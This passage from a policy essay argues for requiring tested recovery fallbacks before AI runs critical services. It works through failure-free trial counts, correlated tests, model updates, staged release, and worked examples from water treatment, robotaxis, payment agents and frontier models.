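For a failure rate of one in 100, this is 2.996 divided by 0.01005, or 298.1, so the company needs 299 trials without a failure. When *q* is small, 3/*q* gives nearly the same answer.

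| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives rounded versions of these figures. The confidence level limits how often a bad fallback passes by luck. If 100 companies each had a fallback that failed once in 100 attempts, about five would get through 299 trials without a failure.

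A failure rate of one in 100 is also a fairly modest standard. If a plant with such a fallback had ten emergencies in its lifetime, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one failed recovery.

If a trial fails, the company can't simply fix the problem and carry on counting. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials in total for the same claim. Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next test should be after a failure ends the last one. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), they found it more cautious to keep the earlier results and assume the repair changed nothing. Suppose the 50th trial fails and engineers correct the procedure. If they treat the corrected procedure as new, they need another 299 clean trials. If they keep the old results and use the 473-trial plan, they need 423 more.

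### What can void the count

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose ten crews each carry out 30 drills, and each crew either knows the procedure or doesn't. If all 300 drills succeed, the company has still tested only ten crews. It can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about a quarter of all crews would fail.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) says it is reasonable to assume that tests are independent when emergencies are rare and everything returns to its starting condition between them, but warns that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures could lead to badly misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a system with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence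 than one that has had some. One likely reason is that tests that merely repeat one another also produce a perfect record.

The trials must also resemble real emergencies. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in later use, and that the testers detect every failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A fallback can also have a hidden dependence, for example if staff can open the manual procedure only through the AI supplier's website.

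Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject the whole approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software does not have a constant chance of failure, because its behaviour depends on stored data and a changing environment. A program that mishandled leap days could start on 1 March 2016 and run without failure for 35,040 hours, until 29 February 2020, and more hours of operation between those dates would not have revealed the fault.

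A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, defends simple calculations as a check on overoptimistic claims. If a company has run too few trials even under ideal assumptions, it has also run too few for real conditions. The figure of 299 is best used this way. A regulator could reject a one-in-100 claim based on only 40 drills, but should not accept one just because the company had completed 299.

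Records also need enough detail to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A log that gave only the total of four errors wouldn't show how many were misses, and they find that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Judging each decision is also difficult, because a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake.

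### When the model changes

Daniels and Tudor argue that a reliability claim applies only to the version that engineers tested, so they would have to repeat the experiment for each new version. A company that updated its AI every month and needed 299 trials each time would have to run about ten trials a day.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer operation, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones.

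The benefit of old evidence also levels off. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor has at least 84.4% confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to only 89.9%. The car's software stays the same throughout the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so a company couldn't use the 120 figure to justify not testing a new model.

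An update need not void all the earlier evidence, however. At the water company, a new model would probably make different mistakes, so engineers would need to check again that the trigger catches them. If the fixed-dose controller shares nothing with the model, the earlier trials of that controller remain good evidence. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to build an independent fallback, since they would have less to retest after each update.

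Small losses can also build up over many updates. If a company allowed each update to lower the recovery success rate by half a percentage point, ten permitted updates could lower it by five points. Lonkar proposes comparing important abilities with a fixed reference version, not just the previous one. Lonkar also warns against reusing a test after using its results to improve the system. A crew that had practised the ten scenarios in last year's drill would need different ones this year.

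### Why testing alone is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby write that even a target of one failure in 1,000 is hard to support by testing. Testers need a random sample of realistic situations, a setup that reproduces the real environment, and a correct way to judge each result. They add that without other information about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*.

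The same tests justify more confidence when engineers know the system's design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have examined a system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. This allows a staged release. About 10,000 hours of testing might support the first 100,000 hours of use, on a small number of copies, and experience from that use would help to justify the next stage.

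Koopman has criticised staged releases that rest only on testing and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts such releases when engineers also have good prior reasons for confidence, though he points out that early users face more risk. They consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

Prior confidence is hard to establish for AI, so Bloomfield and Rushby would surround it with simpler systems. A recovery path fits this argument because it can be simple even when the AI is not. For example, engineers can read the whole program of a controller that holds chlorine at a fixed dose, then use trials to look for what they missed. If the fallback is another neural network, trials have to provide most of the evidence that it works.

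Demonstrating an AI's overall safety takes much more testing than demonstrating that its fallback works. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Showing that they match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock expected such testing to take the fleets of the time decades or centuries. Waymo's fleet now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it does so with passengers on board, and its software changes during that period.

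Benchmark scores would not satisfy a recovery requirement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that average accuracy measures what a system can do. A reliability claim must also state the function, the period and the operating conditions. A model could score 99% on a test of chlorine doses without anyone knowing what happens to the water after a wrong dose.

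### Four systems under the same requirement

An AI that optimises a distillation column could meet the requirement. A separate system can stop the column, and engineers can support the failure figure for that system with the λ*T*/2 calculation and records of similar valves. It is harder to show that crews can keep the column producing by hand. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten would take 29 drills in a row without a failure, which five crews doing one drill each per quarter would need nearly a year and a half to complete. Repeated drills by the same five crews would also be weaker evidence than 29 independent drills. But if manual control failed, the column would stop and the owner would lose money, so a regulator could leave that risk to the company. If the column made the only supply of an essential medicine, the regulator should require the drills too.

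The requirement would cap a robotaxi fleet at the size its operator had handled in load tests. Each simulated emergency would count as one trial, even a blackout involving 1,000 cars, so ruling out a failure rate of one in ten would take 29 varied emergencies. A regulator could also bar the cars from operating in conditions for which the operator had no working fallback, such as flooded streets.

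*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) similarly argues for bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure, because AI struggles with cascading failures and crises beyond its training assumptions. A recovery requirement would help much less when a self-driving car fails to detect a cyclist, since the fallback might never start. Regulators would still need crash data and perception tests.

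A payment agent would meet the recovery requirement for some actions and not for others. Suppose an agent pays suppliers £50,000 a day, and staff check the payments against the invoices the next morning. If the payments leave at once, a fault could send the full £50,000 to the wrong accounts before the check. If the bank holds each payment for 24 hours, staff can still cancel them all. The company could let the agent send up to £2,000 a day immediately for urgent bills, which would limit a day's loss to £2,000 even if none of the money was returned.

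A script could create 299 wrong payments in a test account and cancel them in an afternoon. That would test cancellation, but the company would also have to hide wrong payments among real invoices to see whether its staff noticed them. It couldn't demonstrate refunds the same way, because it doesn't control the people who receive the money. It would probably have to build the refund process itself, since Hapuarachchi found no commercial or open-source agent tool that compensates for an agent's outside actions.

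A requirement to withdraw a frontier model is meaningless once its weights are published, because nobody can recall every copy and there is no recovery path to test. Users of the model could still meet a requirement of their own. For example, a hospital could switch off its copy and show that its doctors can manage without it.

The developer would instead have to show that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby think that red teams, which try to make a model do harm, are suitable for exploring such dangers but fall far short of providing assurance against them. They also suggest protections outside the model, such as controlling dangerous materials and developing antidotes. These could reduce the harm from a misused model without anyone having to find every copy.

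### False assurance and carelessness

The most serious objection is that a passed test may persuade people that a system is safer than it is. Ladkin and Littlewood report hearing from assessors they know that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and claim a safety level, although the mathematics usually doesn't apply. A recovery certificate could invite the same misuse, so it should state which failures it covers, which version of the system the testers used, and how many units failed at once in the test.

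A certificate can also become false when the company saves money on its fallback. Shelby describes a bank that uses an AI assistant for customer enquiries and keeps a contact centre as a fallback. If the assistant works well, the bank will be tempted to cut the centre's staff below the number needed to handle an outage. A rule could require a new test after such cuts, as it would after a software change.

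A reliable fallback might also make companies careless about preventing failures. Suppose recovery fails once in 100 attempts, and the AI's failures rise from one every 1,000 hours to one every 100 hours because managers have stopped worrying about them. Unrecovered failures then become ten times as common, although the fallback still passes every test. Traditional safety engineering tries to prevent faults first, tolerate them second and recover from serious failures only as a last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby reverse part of this order for AI, but they still recommend combining the strategies.

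A regulator could guard against carelessness by limiting how often the fallback may start. If a company assumed one failure every 1,000 hours in its safety argument but recorded one every 100, its permission would lapse until it had reduced the rate. The company might hide failures or delay using the fallback to stay within the limit, so the count should come from a record it can't edit.

### Cost and delay

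If each drill takes two hours and involves three people, 299 drills take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A large utility could absorb that, but a water company with 12 employees would lose about 8% of its labour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* is looking for ways to protect "cyber-poor" operators of services that lives depend on. These operators would struggle most with a uniform rule, and might go without useful AI or use it informally without telling anyone.

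The supplier could bear much of this cost by testing a standard fixed-dose controller thousands of times and giving every customer the results. Each water company would then only need to confirm that the controller was properly installed and that its own staff could meet the time limit. The amount of testing could also depend on the stakes. Shelby's framework combines the importance of a service with how easily something else can replace the AI, and recommends only light treatment when the service is unimportant and the AI is easy to replace.

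Assurance for the most critical flight software typically costs more than developing the software, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. They say the purpose of assurance is to help engineers anticipate hazards and find creative ways around them, not to slow development. But the work takes time, and people may die while they wait for a better system.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on numbers that are often uncertain. Suppose an AI would save ten lives a year, and a recovery requirement delays it by six months, so five people die whom it would have saved. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that would kill 100 people without a tested fallback, and that the fallback would prevent 90% of those deaths. The requirement then saves an average of 18 lives over ten years, for a net gain of 13. If the chance of failure is only 0.2% a year, the requirement saves fewer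 than two lives, which is less than the five lost to the delay. A staged release would reduce the deaths from delay in both cases, because some people could benefit while testing continued.

### Finding dependence early

The main benefit of a gate is that a company learns what it can't do without the AI while it can still change course, which is also why Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place soon. Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules. The bank may never have decided to depend entirely on the model. A drill before the switch would reveal the dependence while the old rules still existed, and the bank could choose to keep them up to date. Without that drill, it might discover the dependence during an outage three years later and have to write new rules then.

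A recovery test is also unusually easy for outsiders to check. An inspector can test the water company's fallback by arriving unannounced one night, having someone switch off the AI, and measuring the chlorine and the flow. This requires no help from the model's developer, whereas judging whether the model is safe might require its weights, its training data and a theory of how it works.
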